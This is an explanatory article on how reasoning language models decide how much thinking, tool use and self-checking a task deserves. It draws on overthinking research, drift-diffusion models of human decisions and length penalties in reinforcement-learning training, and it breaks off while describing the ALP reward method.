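# How language models decide how much effort and checking a task deserves

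## What effort means in a language model

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Since late 2024, most leading models have also been reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The length of this reasoning isn't fixed in advance. The same model can answer one question immediately and write a long essay's worth of reasoning before answering the next. It may also search the web, run a program or recheck an earlier result. Effort usually means how much of this work a model does on a task.

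### Tokens, reasoning and reward

Models read and write text in tokens, short pieces that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. A model writes one token at a time. Each token takes a full pass of computation and then becomes part of the text the model is continuing. Writing out the steps of a task can help because the model can use each step when it writes the later ones.

Reasoning tokens are the tokens a model writes before its final answer. The field calls this process "thinking", though Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, warns readers not to take such terms literally. A special end-of-thinking token marks where the reasoning ends and the answer begins. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a model may produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Users rarely see them, because OpenAI withholds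 the raw text and Anthropic, the company behind Claude, shows a summary or nothing, but both companies charge for every token. In a sample usage record on Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking*, 312 of 348 output tokens were used for thinking.

Models learn the habit mostly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works best where a program can do the grading, such as for a mathematics problem with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The best-documented early case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its first version, R1-Zero, earned reward only for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Although DeepSeek did not reward length or checking, responses grew steadily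 longer during training, and the model began to recheck its steps, often after writing the word "wait". Over the same period, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### What a model can spend

A model has three things to spend: reasoning tokens, tool calls and self-checks.

Companies bill reasoning tokens as output, which is several times more expensive than input. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models of late 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, so 10,000 tokens of thinking cost 40 cents. Reasoning also takes time, because the model produces tokens one after another while the user waits, and it counts toward the limit on a response's length. OpenAI warns that a response can hit that limit before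 the reasoning ends, leaving the customer to pay for no answer, and advises developers to leave at least 25,000 tokens free when they start out.

A tool call is a request from the model to an outside program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. OpenAI's *Pricing* page, as of September 2026, lists web search at $10 per 1,000 calls. That is one cent per search, the same price as 200 output tokens from the company's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also charges for the search results the model reads. Running code requires renting a small computer, which costs between 3 cents and $1.92 for a twenty-minute session, depending on its memory. Each call also takes time, and the model often does more thinking about the result.

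In a self-check, the model re-examines an answer or action it has already produced. A check uses more reasoning tokens, more tool calls or both, and has no separate charge beyond these. Anthropic observed that at higher effort levels, Fable 5.2 sometimes starts subagents (further model instances with their own assignments) to review its work, and subagents can account for a large part of a session's cost.

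### One easy question and one hard one

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, for the sum of 2 and 3. It had the right answer after 39 tokens. In its second solution, it spent another 109 tokens breaking the addition into smaller steps, and in its third it imagined counting objects. The fourth solution repeated the third, and the fifth repeated the second. The seventh was a real check, which used subtraction to test the sum in 29 tokens. The model then went through algebra, binary and Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic or a programming language might change the result. The full response ran to 13 solutions and 901 tokens, and every solution gave the answer 5.

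The same model fared differently on a hard mathematics problem that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace step by step in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. Within 411 tokens, the model had recognised that the equations resembled ellipses centred at (0,0) and (20,11), and had proposed setting the two expressions equal to find the points they share. Wang and colleagues judge this approach sound, but the model dropped it. It moved between algebra, geometry and optimisation through 25 separate lines of thought, generated about 7,270 more tokens, and finished with a guess that its reasoning did not support.

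Both runs contain a series of points at which something else could have happened. (The last column supposes a model with tools.)

| Point in the response | Stop? | Check? | Look up or compute? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2+3, token 39: first answer | Yes, the task is done | One subtraction, about 29 tokens | A calculator adds cost and nothing else |
| 2+3, after each later solution | Yes, every time | Only a new method adds anything | No |
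| Ellipses, token 411: first idea | Too early | Compare the set-up with the problem | Have a program solve the equations |
| Ellipses, at each change of approach | Too early | Ask whether the old idea had actually failed | The same program, still unused |
| Ellipses, token 7,681: the guess | Only with a warning to the user | Test the guess against the equations | Compute the answer numerically |

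### Overthinking and underthinking

Overthinking is spending thought, checks or actions that do not improve the result, or that make it worse. In the addition example, it begins at token 40, or at about token 70 if we allow the model one subtraction. At Fable 5.2's prices, the extra 862 tokens would cost about three and a half cents for one question and about $34,000 for a million such questions. The example was not unusual. Chen and colleagues ran two reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems, from elementary school to competition level. In more than 92% of the responses that reached the correct answer, the first solution was already right.

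Longer reasoning can also make a model perform worse. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that each problem has its own best reasoning length, beyond which R1's performance declines. One proposed explanation, which *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) credits to Wu and colleagues, is that every step has some chance of error and the errors accumulate.

Underthinking is stopping, or dropping a promising line, when more work would probably have improved the result. In the ellipse problem, the model dropped a promising line. Definitions vary between papers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "underthinking" only for reasoning that is abnormally short or missing, so a response of 7,681 tokens would hardly qualify. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines overthinking as additional thought tokens that bring no gain in performance,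 which describes most of the ellipse response. The model used thousands of tokens without benefit and too few on the one idea that might have worked, so the same response can show both overthinking and underthinking, and the two are not simply opposite ends of a scale of length.

The definition of underthinking depends on what an abandoned idea would probably have led to, which nobody can observe. Wang and colleagues estimated this by giving two other models the abandoned thought and the correct answer, then asking whether the thought could lead to the answer. On a test set of 90 thoughts whose correctness was known, this method was right about 82% of the time. By this method, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one workable thought. That share may be too high, since a model that has seen the answer is more likely to judge that a thought leads to it.

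### Amount, fit and cause

Discussions of effort often conflate how many tokens a model uses, whether that amount suits the task, and what determined it. The amount is a count that appears on the bill. Judging whether it suits the task means comparing the result with what the model would have achieved using more or fewer tokens. The cause could lie in the model's training, a setting the user chose, the wording of the request, or how the reasoning has gone so far.

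Adaptive compute means varying the amount of computation according to what each task needs. By token count alone, R1 does this, using fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. But DeepSeek acknowledges that the model still overthinks easy questions. Chen and colleagues found that as problems in their hardest set got easier, responses got shorter but the models re-solved each problem more times. The average rose from 3.0 rounds to 3.7 for QwQ and from 3.9 to 4.6 for R1. Token use that rises with difficulty is therefore evidence of adaptive compute, but it doesn't prove that a model uses only the computation each task needs.

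How much effort suits a task also depends on how serious an error would be. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. Among the reasoning models whose results it highlights, the average ranged from 154 thinking tokens to over 3,300. The paper concludes that this thinking often brings no improvement, but some of its figures show a small gain. Qwen3-8B, a small model that can run with thinking on or off, scored 95.9% without thinking and 98.1% with it, using 1,588 tokens a question. Those two points aren't worth the extra tokens to someone converting metres to centimetres, but they might be well worth them to someone converting drug doses.

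Of the three, the cause of effort is the hardest to identify from a response. R1-Zero's long reasoning came from training, with no instruction to write at length. A developer can also choose an effort setting, typically on a scale from low to max, or add a sentence such as "Please think hard before responding", which Anthropic says encourages Claude to think on that turn. Effort also depends on the work already done. When Claude makes a chain of tool calls, it typically does most of its reasoning at the start and may do none in later steps that only process results. These causes also interact. Claude Fable 5.1 usually obeyed a line telling it to answer directly without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests the same line did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Someone who sees a model use 901 tokens on 2+3 knows the amount and can judge whether it suits the task, but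 cannot tell from the response alone whether to change the prompt, the setting or the model.

### Why counting tokens is only a rough measure

Reasoning tokens are the standard measure of effort because they are easy to count, but they are a poor guide to useful work. Chen and colleagues grouped a model's 13 solutions to 2+3 and found seven distinct methods. The solutions that first used each method made up only 36% of the tokens.

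The token count also misses some of the work. A model that runs a ten-line program may avoid writing thousands of tokens of arithmetic, so it counts as having made less effort. A model can also reason in its visible answer. Aggarwal and colleagues count only the tokens that a model marks as thinking, so Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched off has zero thinking tokens on their easy questions. In the same mode, it wrote an average of 2,229 tokens on their hard questions.

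Token counts are even less reliable for comparisons between models. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. In OpenAI's September price list, a million output tokens cost $1.20 from the cheapest GPT-5.6 model and $50 from GPT-6 Astra. The same number of tokens can also take different amounts of time, since Anthropic sells a faster mode of Fable 5.2 at double the price per token. Token counts are most reliable for one model, on one set of tasks, with the same tools.

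### From o1 to models that choose

OpenAI announced o1, the model that made this approach popular, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that accuracy rose with both more reinforcement learning and more thinking time, and that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 12% for its predecessor GPT-4o. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison singled out "reasoning tokens", which users are billed for but cannot see, as the most interesting new feature. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a published training recipe. At that time, users who wanted reasoning generally chose a separate model for it. In February 2025 Anthropic combined direct answers and extended thinking in a single model and let users set the thinking budget, as The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Claude 3.7 Sonnet hybrid AI model*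 reported. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router based its choice on the request's complexity, its need for tools and any stated wish for hard thinking, and the company planned to merge the two models. By July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with five or six effort settings per model size, Raschka described reasoning models as a standard part of new releases. The newest models give users less control over reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set its effort to "none", and Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that set a fixed thinking budget or try to switch thinking off. Claude may still answer a simple factual question without using reasoning tokens, but the model decides this for each request.

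## How human decision research explains trading speed for accuracy

In the 1940s, statisticians solved the problem of when to stop collecting evidence and decide. Choosing how long to think before answering is a version of that problem, and psychologists later turned the solution into a model of quick human choices. The time a person takes to answer depends on both how fast good evidence comes in and how much evidence they require before answering, and the model separates the two. It can also be used to work out how much evidence is worth requiring, which gives a standard for what counts as too much or too little thought.

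### The sequential probability ratio test

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% of the time or 40% of the time, and a tester has to find out which. One way is to fix the number of tosses in advance. A tester who tosses the coin 35 times and picks the side that came up more often is wrong a little under 12% of the time.

During the Second World War, George Barnard and Abraham Wald independently developed a better method, the sequential probability ratio test. After every toss, the tester computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the tosses so far if the coin favours heads divided by their probability if it favours tails. Each head multiplies this ratio by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each tail divides it by 1.5. The tester stops when the ratio reaches an upper or a lower limit. If the upper limit is 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, and the lower limit is its inverse,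 the test ends when heads or tails leads by five. The error rate is again just under 12%, but the test takes 19 tosses on average instead of 35. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The tester saves tosses when the early results clearly favor one side. If the first five tosses are all heads, the tester stops there, while the fixed test would go on for another thirty. The ratio depends only on how far one side leads the other, so five heads in a row give the same ratio as 30 heads and 25 tails. A tester who needed 55 tosses is therefore exactly as likely to be right as one who needed five.

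### The drift-diffusion model

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each toss then moves a running total up or down by a fixed step, and the test ends when the total hits a limit. As the steps get smaller and more frequent, this process approaches the drift-diffusion model, the standard model of evidence accumulation, which Roger Ratcliff applied to human choices in 1978. In a typical experiment, a person watches a cloud of moving dots and says whether they are drifting left or right. The dots provide noisy evidence, and the person answers once the running total reaches the limit for one side.

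The total x starts at zero. Over each short interval dt it changes by

dx = v dt + dW

where v is the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence builds towards the correct answer, and dW is random noise, here of unit strength. The person answers correctly if x reaches +a first and wrongly if it reaches −a first, so a is the decision threshold. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, give the two results that matter most:

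error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The term exp(2av) is the odds of being right. The fraction a/v is how long the total would take to reach the threshold without noise. The factor tanh(av) lies between 0 and 1 and equals the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

With a drift of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, the odds of a right answer are exp(1), or 2.72 to 1. The error rate is therefore 27%, and the mean time is 2 × 0.46, or 0.92 units. A threshold of 2 gives 12% errors in 3.05 units, and a threshold of 3 gives 5% errors in 5.43 units. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 removes about seven percentage points of error per extra unit of time, but raising it from 2 to 3 removes only about three.

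If the drift halves to 0.25, as if the dots had become harder to read, and the threshold stays at 2, errors rise to 27% and the mean time rises to 3.70. Getting back to 12% errors takes a threshold of 4 and a mean time of 12.2, four times as long as with the original drift. Slower answers are therefore less accurate when the task is harder, but more accurate when the person is more cautious. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) gives the usual interpretation, that difficulty affects the quality of the evidence and instructions to be fast or accurate affect how much of it a person requires.

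### What sets the best threshold

These formulas show how much time greater accuracy takes, but not how much accuracy to aim for. In 1965, the psychologist Ward Edwards worked out the answer for someone who wants to minimise the mean decision time plus q times the error rate, where q is the amount of decision time that counts as much as one error. Another goal is to maximise reward rate, the number of correct answers per unit of time. The best threshold then depends on how long the person must wait between one decision and the next. The table gives the solutions to both equations, as Bogacz and colleagues write them, for a drift of 0.5.

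| Threshold | Errors | Mean time | Best if one error costs | Best for reward rate if the wait is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 0.92 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 12% | 3.05 | 22.5 | 16.8 |
| 3 | 5% | 5.43 | 52 | 44 |

The wait matters because an error wastes a chance at a reward. If the next chance comes immediately, little is lost, and quick guessing is worthwhile. With a wait of 5.4 units, a threshold of 1 yields about 115 correct answers per 1,000 units of time, while the far more accurate threshold of 3 yields 88. Researchers like reward rate because it doesn't require them to decide how bad an error is. But it counts only the time a wrong answer took, so it is a poor goal for someone working out a drug dose.

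Tasks of intermediate difficulty deserve the most thought. If the penalty for an error stays at 22.5, the best threshold for an easy task with a drift of 2 is 1.28, and the person answers after 0.63 units of time with fewer than 1% errors. For a nearly hopeless task with a drift of 0.1, the best threshold is only 0.56. The person should answer after 0.32 units and accept being wrong 47% of the time, because more evidence would improve the answer too slowly to justify the extra time. A reasoning model that writes more as problems get harder is therefore right to do so only up to a certain level of difficulty.

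All this assumes that the person knows the drift in advance. Usually people don't, but they can learn about it as they wait. If the total is still near zero after some time, the task is probably hard, and a big lead isn't worth waiting for. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, a 2018 review, notes that lowering the threshold over time is the best policy when the strength of the evidence varies unpredictably and is sometimes weak, or when there is a strict deadline.

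In a 1988 study by Busemeyer and Rapoport, participants chose thresholds close to those that minimise Edwards's sum. People do worse when their thresholds are judged by reward rate. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, cite work by Holmes and Cohen in which people gathered too much evidence before deciding. This is surprising because research on judgement has often concluded that people think too little. Bogacz and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including that people care more about being right than about modest rewards. If so, people who overthink by the experimenter's standard may not be overthinking by their own.

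The same cost-benefit reasoning extends beyond thresholds. In *The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013), control means the mental effort of holding to a goal against distraction or habit. In the Stroop task, for example, a person must name the colour a word is printed in, and the habit of reading the word gets in the way. The paper defines the value of applying a control signal as

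EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The sum is over all possible outcomes, and the value of each includes the later rewards it makes possible. A signal has an identity (which process to engage) and an intensity (how strongly), and the best signal has the highest expected value. Edwards's problem is a special case where only the threshold is chosen, an error has a value of −q and the cost term is time. The general formula also covers choosing between different ways of working.

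The formula implies that a large reward justifies effort only if the effort changes the chance of getting it. In two studies reported in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* (2021), people performed best when they expected a high reward and believed that trying harder would help. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment* (2025) reports that people tend to respond faster when success earns a reward, and more slowly and accurately when failure brings a penalty.

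Working out how much thought a problem deserves itself takes thought. Lieder and Griffiths also score a way of thinking by the usefulness of its result minus a penalty for the time and mental resources it uses. They propose that evolution and learning have mostly worked out in advance which ways of thinking score best and left people with simple rules, so people don't calculate the scores for each decision. In a language model, training would have to supply such rules.

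### When people are told to hurry

The theory makes a prediction that is easy to test. Telling people to be fast should lower the threshold without changing the drift, since the instruction doesn't change the dots.

Ratcliff and Rouder's *Modeling response times for two choice decisions* (1998) reports the classic experiment. Participants judged whether a patch of pixels was light or dark, and were told sometimes to be fast and sometimes to be accurate. Each person completed about 4,000 trials under each instruction, according to a later *Reanalysis of Ratcliff and Rouder (1998) with Diffusion Model and LBA*. A model in which the instructions changed only the threshold described the results well, including the errors and the spread of response times.

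Later researchers let the other parameters vary too, and found that speed instructions sometimes changed the drift as well as the threshold. This was unexpected, because telling someone to settle for less evidence shouldn't change the quality of the evidence, which the drift measures. In a memory experiment in *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory*, the estimated threshold rose from 0.08 under speed instructions to 0.17 under accuracy instructions, as expected. But the drift fell from 0.08 to 0.05, so the hurried participants appeared to be getting better evidence. In most of the anomalous results, pressure for speed has the opposite effect on drift. *Vision for the blind* (2020) lists six studies in which it lowered the estimated drift, and describes such results as having "no natural interpretation" within the model.

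In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) ran the most demanding test of that model. Twenty people each completed 5,000 trials, judging which way a briefly flashed striped patch was tilted, at five levels of contrast and under five levels of time pressure. The main analysis excludes five people who could not respond fast enough in the fastest condition. When they let time pressure change only the threshold and contrast change only the drift, the model missed several clear patterns in the response times. When they let all the parameters vary, time pressure and contrast each changed every parameter, and the fit was still imperfect.

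Practice seems to affect whether asking people for accuracy changes drift. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning* (2014), asking for accuracy raised both threshold and drift, but the effect on drift was significant only at the beginning of training. A 2026 study of autistic and non-autistic children found no sign that instructions changed drift, and its data were about 14 times more probable if they did not than if they did. The findings may differ partly because the models treat drift as constant within a trial. *“Reliable organisms from unreliable components” revisited* (2023) discusses a proposal that the quality of evidence changes during the trial. If the evidence starts poor and improves, people who answer early will have used mostly poor evidence, and a model with one fixed drift will estimate a lower drift for them.

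Instructions changed the threshold in all these experiments. Whether they changed anything else depended on the task and the people. Slower, more accurate responses are good evidence that people became more cautious, but they don't show that nothing else changed.

### Why slow answers are often wrong

The comparisons so far have been between conditions, where the same people take longer and make fewer errors under some instructions than under others. Researchers can also compare faster and slower answers given under the same instructions. The relation between response time and accuracy within one condition is called conditional accuracy, and it often goes the opposite way, with slower answers being less accurate.

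Van Maanen, Katsimpokis and van Campen (2018), in *Fast and slow errors*, describe three common patterns in the timing of errors. Errors can be mostly fast, as when a signal on the left of the screen triggers a left-hand response before the person has worked out that the right hand was correct. In the model, such errors arise when the total happens to start closer to the wrong threshold. Errors can also be spread evenly over fast and slow answers. The basic drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern because its slow answers are as reliable as its fast ones, just as the coin tester who needed 55 tosses was as reliable as the one who needed five. Finally, errors can be mostly slow. Van Maanen and colleagues note that researchers sometimes read this as a sign of urgency, meaning that people lower their standards as time runs out.

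Slow errors don't need urgency, though. A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough. Suppose half the tasks have a drift of 1 and half have a drift of 0.25, and the person uses the same constant threshold for all of them. The formulas give these results:

| Threshold | Errors overall | Mean time of right answers | Mean time of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 9% | 5.1 | 7.6 |

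In both rows, wrong answers are slower than right ones because most of them come from the hard tasks, which take longer whether or not the answer is right. But when the person raises the threshold and spends more time on every task, errors fall by a third. Someone who looked at only one row might wrongly advise the person to think less.

Simulations in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (2014) confirm that variation in drift alone can make accuracy fall steadily with response time, which closely resembles the effect of a falling threshold. A researcher therefore can't tell from a downward slope which of the two caused it. The slope can also change with the instructions. For Rafiei and Rahnev's participants, errors were 38 milliseconds faster than correct answers in the "fast" condition and 51 milliseconds slower in the "extremely slow" one.

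Plotting a language model's accuracy against the length of its reasoning can mislead in the same way. Long responses may be wrong more often simply because models write more when questions are hard. To find out whether more reasoning helps, a researcher has to vary the amount of reasoning on the same questions.

### From people to language models

Each quantity in the decision model has a plausible counterpart in a language model.

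| Quantity | In a human experiment | In a language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | What the person sees of the dots | Reasoning steps, tool results and self-checks |
| Drift rate | How clearly the dots move one way | How much each reasoning token improves the chance of a right answer |
| Starting point | A leaning before the dots appear | The answer the model would favour with no reasoning |
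| Decision threshold | How sure the person must be to answer | How strong the case must be before the end-of-thinking token |
| Decision time | Seconds from evidence to choice | Reasoning tokens |
| Non-decision time | Seeing the dots and pressing the key | Reading the prompt and writing out the answer |
| Cost of time | Rewards missed while deciding | The price of tokens and tool calls, and the user's wait |
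| Cost of an error | A lost reward or a penalty | Harm to the user or, in training, a lost reward |
| Falling threshold | Settling for less as a deadline nears | Settling for less as the token limit nears |
| Identity of the control signal | Naming the colour or reading the word | Answering directly, reasoning or calling a tool |
| Conditional accuracy | Accuracy of fast and slow answers under one instruction | Accuracy of short and long responses at one effort setting |

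The fit is loosest in the first row. The dots keep moving in the same direction whatever the viewer believes, but a language model writes most of its own evidence. A mistake in one step becomes part of the text from which the model writes the next, so the drift can turn negative halfway through a response. Some of what the model writes also adds no new evidence. In *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026), models counted letters, and their reasoning mostly went over letters already in the prompt. A tool result is more like the dots because it comes from outside the model.

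Correlated errors cause a related problem. Wald's test assumes that each observation is independent of the others, which is why many weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence. If the errors in repeated attempts have a correlation of 0.2, averaging any number of attempts reduces error no more than averaging five independent ones. The 13 solutions to 2+3 that QwQ wrote out were not 13 independent tests. A shared misconception is worse, because it pushes every attempt in the same direction. Bogacz and colleagues analyze the human version of this case. If the drift varies from trial to trial around an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it favors the wrong answer on 16% of trials. No threshold can bring the error rate below 16%, and on those trials extra evidence makes the person more likely to be wrong.

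The formulas above also need exactly two possible answers. Researchers can extend the approach to a short list of answers, and *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models on a choice among four buttons. An essay or a computer program has no such list, so the remaining yes-or-no question is whether the current draft is good enough to hand over. A model's evidence for answering it comes largely from its own self-checks.

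Finally, Ratcliff and Rouder meant their model for decisions that take less than about a second, and warned that slower ones may involve several attempts. A reasoning model can spend minutes on a problem, dropping one method and starting another. One running total with one threshold might describe a single attempt, but it has no term for the decision to switch methods. The language model in the ellipse problem went wrong at that decision.

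## How training sets the amount of thinking

A person in an experiment can become more careful as soon as someone asks for accuracy. A language model's response to such a request is largely learned during training, so it depends on what the training rewarded. Rewarding only correct answers does not push the model to use fewer tokens. If there is also a penalty for each token, the model has to learn which tasks gain enough from longer reasoning to outweigh the penalty.

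### Why rewarding only correct answers lengthens reasoning

DeepSeek-R1's training recipe gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. According to Raschka, DeepSeek also tried using the intermediate reasoning as a training signal but found that it did not help. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that when only the outcome is scored, the whole reward arrives at the last token and does not show which earlier tokens contributed to it. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, even those that repeated a check for the third time.

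Training then compares attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds four times. The average reward is 0.5, so each success scores half a point above average and each failure half a point below. If the successes tended to be longer, perhaps because they included a check that caught a mistake, training shifts the model towards longer responses. If length made no difference to success, this comparison doesn't push the model back towards shorter ones.

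When all eight attempts at a problem succeed, each earns exactly the average reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore never corrects a model that uses 901 tokens on 2+3 and always answers 5. The model applies habits from harder problems, where the extra checking sometimes helped.

The way training is calculated can also make responses longer. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, describe how GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, divides the training signal for each response by the response's length. Each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token one, so long wrong answers become less common more slowly than short ones. A later variant, DAPO, removes this difference by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group of responses.

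R1-Zero's growing responses are the best-known example of the effect, but it also appears in much smaller models. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent through five rounds of reinforcement learning, and its reasoning grew longer over the rounds. The longer reasoning made training more expensive, and versions of the model that wrote very long responses were harder to improve in later rounds. From the third round on, the researchers added a length penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows with the number of tokens. The penalty limited the growth without noticeably harming performance.

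Long training runs need not produce ever longer responses if a penalty is in place. Reflection used such a penalty for its model Beam, and *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes response lengths over more than 100 million attempts. The median length varied by at most a third while the mix of training tasks stayed the same. The larger shifts came when Reflection changed the mix towards longer tasks.

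### The best length when tokens have a price

How long should a model reason if each token has a price? Suppose its accuracy after l tokens of reasoning is

accuracy = p − c × exp(−l/L)

Here p is the accuracy the model would approach with unlimited reasoning, and c is how much of that accuracy depends on reasoning at all. L measures how slowly the reasoning pays off. Every further L tokens closes about 63% of the remaining gap. If each token costs k, the average reward is

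reward = p − c × exp(−l/L) − k × l

One more token raises accuracy by (c/L) × exp(−l/L) and costs k. At first the gain may be larger than the cost, but it shrinks as the response grows, and the best place to stop is where the two are equal. Solving for l gives

best length = L × ln(c/(Lk))

When c/L is smaller than k, the penalty for even the first token outweighs its benefit. The logarithm is then negative, and the best length is zero. When k is zero, as it is when training rewards only correct answers, there is no best length, because every extra token still helps a little.

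The table uses p = 0.9, c = 0.6 and k = 0.0001. A model that answers immediately is right 30% of the time on all four tasks. The tasks differ only in how slowly reasoning improves accuracy.

| L | Best length in tokens | Accuracy at that length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1,242 | 85% |
| 2,000 | 2,197 | 70% |
| 4,000 | 1,622 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 30% |

Intermediate tasks get the most reasoning, as in the drift-diffusion model. The peak is at L = c/(ek), or roughly 2,207 tokens here, where e is about 2.718. As L increases past that point, the model should reason less and less, and on the slowest task it should guess.

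For the slowest task, in the last row, 30,000 tokens would raise the model's accuracy from 30% to 87%. That gain is worth a little over half a correct answer, but at k = 0.0001 the penalty for the tokens equals the value of three. Whether k should be this high depends on how much the user values a correct answer. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of 40 cents for 10,000 tokens, k = 0.0001 suits someone who would pay 40 cents for a correct answer. For someone who would pay $40, k should be a hundred times smaller, and the best length is then about 41,000 tokens for the slowest task and about 3,500 for the fastest.

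A developer who trains with a single value of k is deciding for all these users at once.

### How DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash learns several prices

DeepSeek trained one model at a whole range of prices. As *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains, every training prompt starts with a line that states an effort value b between 1 and 100. The model makes several attempts at the same problem under each of several effort values. Each attempt earns its usual reward minus a penalty:

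penalty = min(C, k(b) × l/N)

In this formula l is the number of reasoning tokens, N is a reference length and C is a cap on the deduction. The coefficient k(b) sets the price, and it falls exponentially as effort rises:

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min)/τ)

The penalty is k₀ at b_min, the lowest effort value used in training. Each time the effort value rises by τ, the penalty falls to about 37% of its previous value.

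DeepSeek then compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same problem under the same effort value, so a long high-effort response is never compared with a short low-effort one. The model learns how to respond at each effort value separately, and only the line in the prompt indicates which value applies.

The exponential makes the effort value behave like an evenly marked dial. The best length contains the logarithm of the price, and the logarithm of an exponential is a straight line. Putting DeepSeek's price into the earlier formula gives

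best length = best length at b_min + (L/τ) × (b − b_min)

Raising the effort value by τ therefore adds L tokens, whatever the starting point. The next table shows this for the same four tasks, with a penalty of 0.0001 per token at the lowest effort.

| L | Lowest effort | Effort raised by τ | Effort raised by 2τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 1,242 | 1,742 | 2,242 |
| 2,000 | 2,197 | 4,197 | 6,197 |
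| 4,000 | 1,622 | 5,622 | 9,622 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 4,892 | 14,892 |

(The slowest task gains less than 10,000 tokens in the first step because it starts below the point where any reasoning pays.)

Higher effort also changes which tasks get the most reasoning. The task with L = 2,000 gets the most at the lowest setting, and the slowest task gets the most two steps up. A good high-effort setting therefore makes the model try to solve tasks on which it should guess at low effort, rather than just lengthening every response by the same factor.

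DeepSeek's measurements roughly fit this. Between effort 25 and effort 100, the average response grew by about 91 tokens per effort point on the 2026 AIME and by about 760 on MathArena Apex 2025, a much harder set of mathematics problems. But DeepSeek presents the derivation as a motivation for its formula and doesn't claim that real lengths must grow linearly with effort. They might not, for example, because the effort line may change the model's whole approach to a problem, and because tasks with tools take a varying number of turns.

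The cap complicates this further, because a response that has reached it can continue without additional penalty. Suppose the cap, C, is 0.3, which a response at the lowest effort reaches after 3,000 tokens. On the slowest task, guessing gets an average reward of 0.3. A 30,000-token response is right 87% of the time and its penalty is capped at 0.3, so its average reward is 0.57. The cap therefore changes the best policy on this task from no reasoning to as much reasoning as possible. DeepSeek notes that its derivation does not cover this region.

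### Prices that depend on the task

The tables show that a flat per-token penalty rewards judging how much reasoning each task needs, as well as brevity. The model gets the highest reward by reasoning for 2,197 tokens on one task and guessing on another, provided it can tell them apart. This is because correct answers are still rewarded, so shortening responses raises the total reward only if the model doesn't lose too many correct answers.

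However, a fixed penalty per token falls heavily on tasks that need many tokens, so several training methods soften it. FrogNano's training applies a length deduction only to successful attempts. The deduction starts above a set number of tokens and grows with the logarithm of the length, so going from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens adds no more to it than going from 10,000 to 20,000. Failed attempts receive zero reward regardless of length. Kim and colleagues wanted to rank correct solutions by efficiency without further penalizing failed exploration.

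ALP, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues compare, makes the price depend on how often the model currently solves the problem. Its reward is

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × length × (solve rate)

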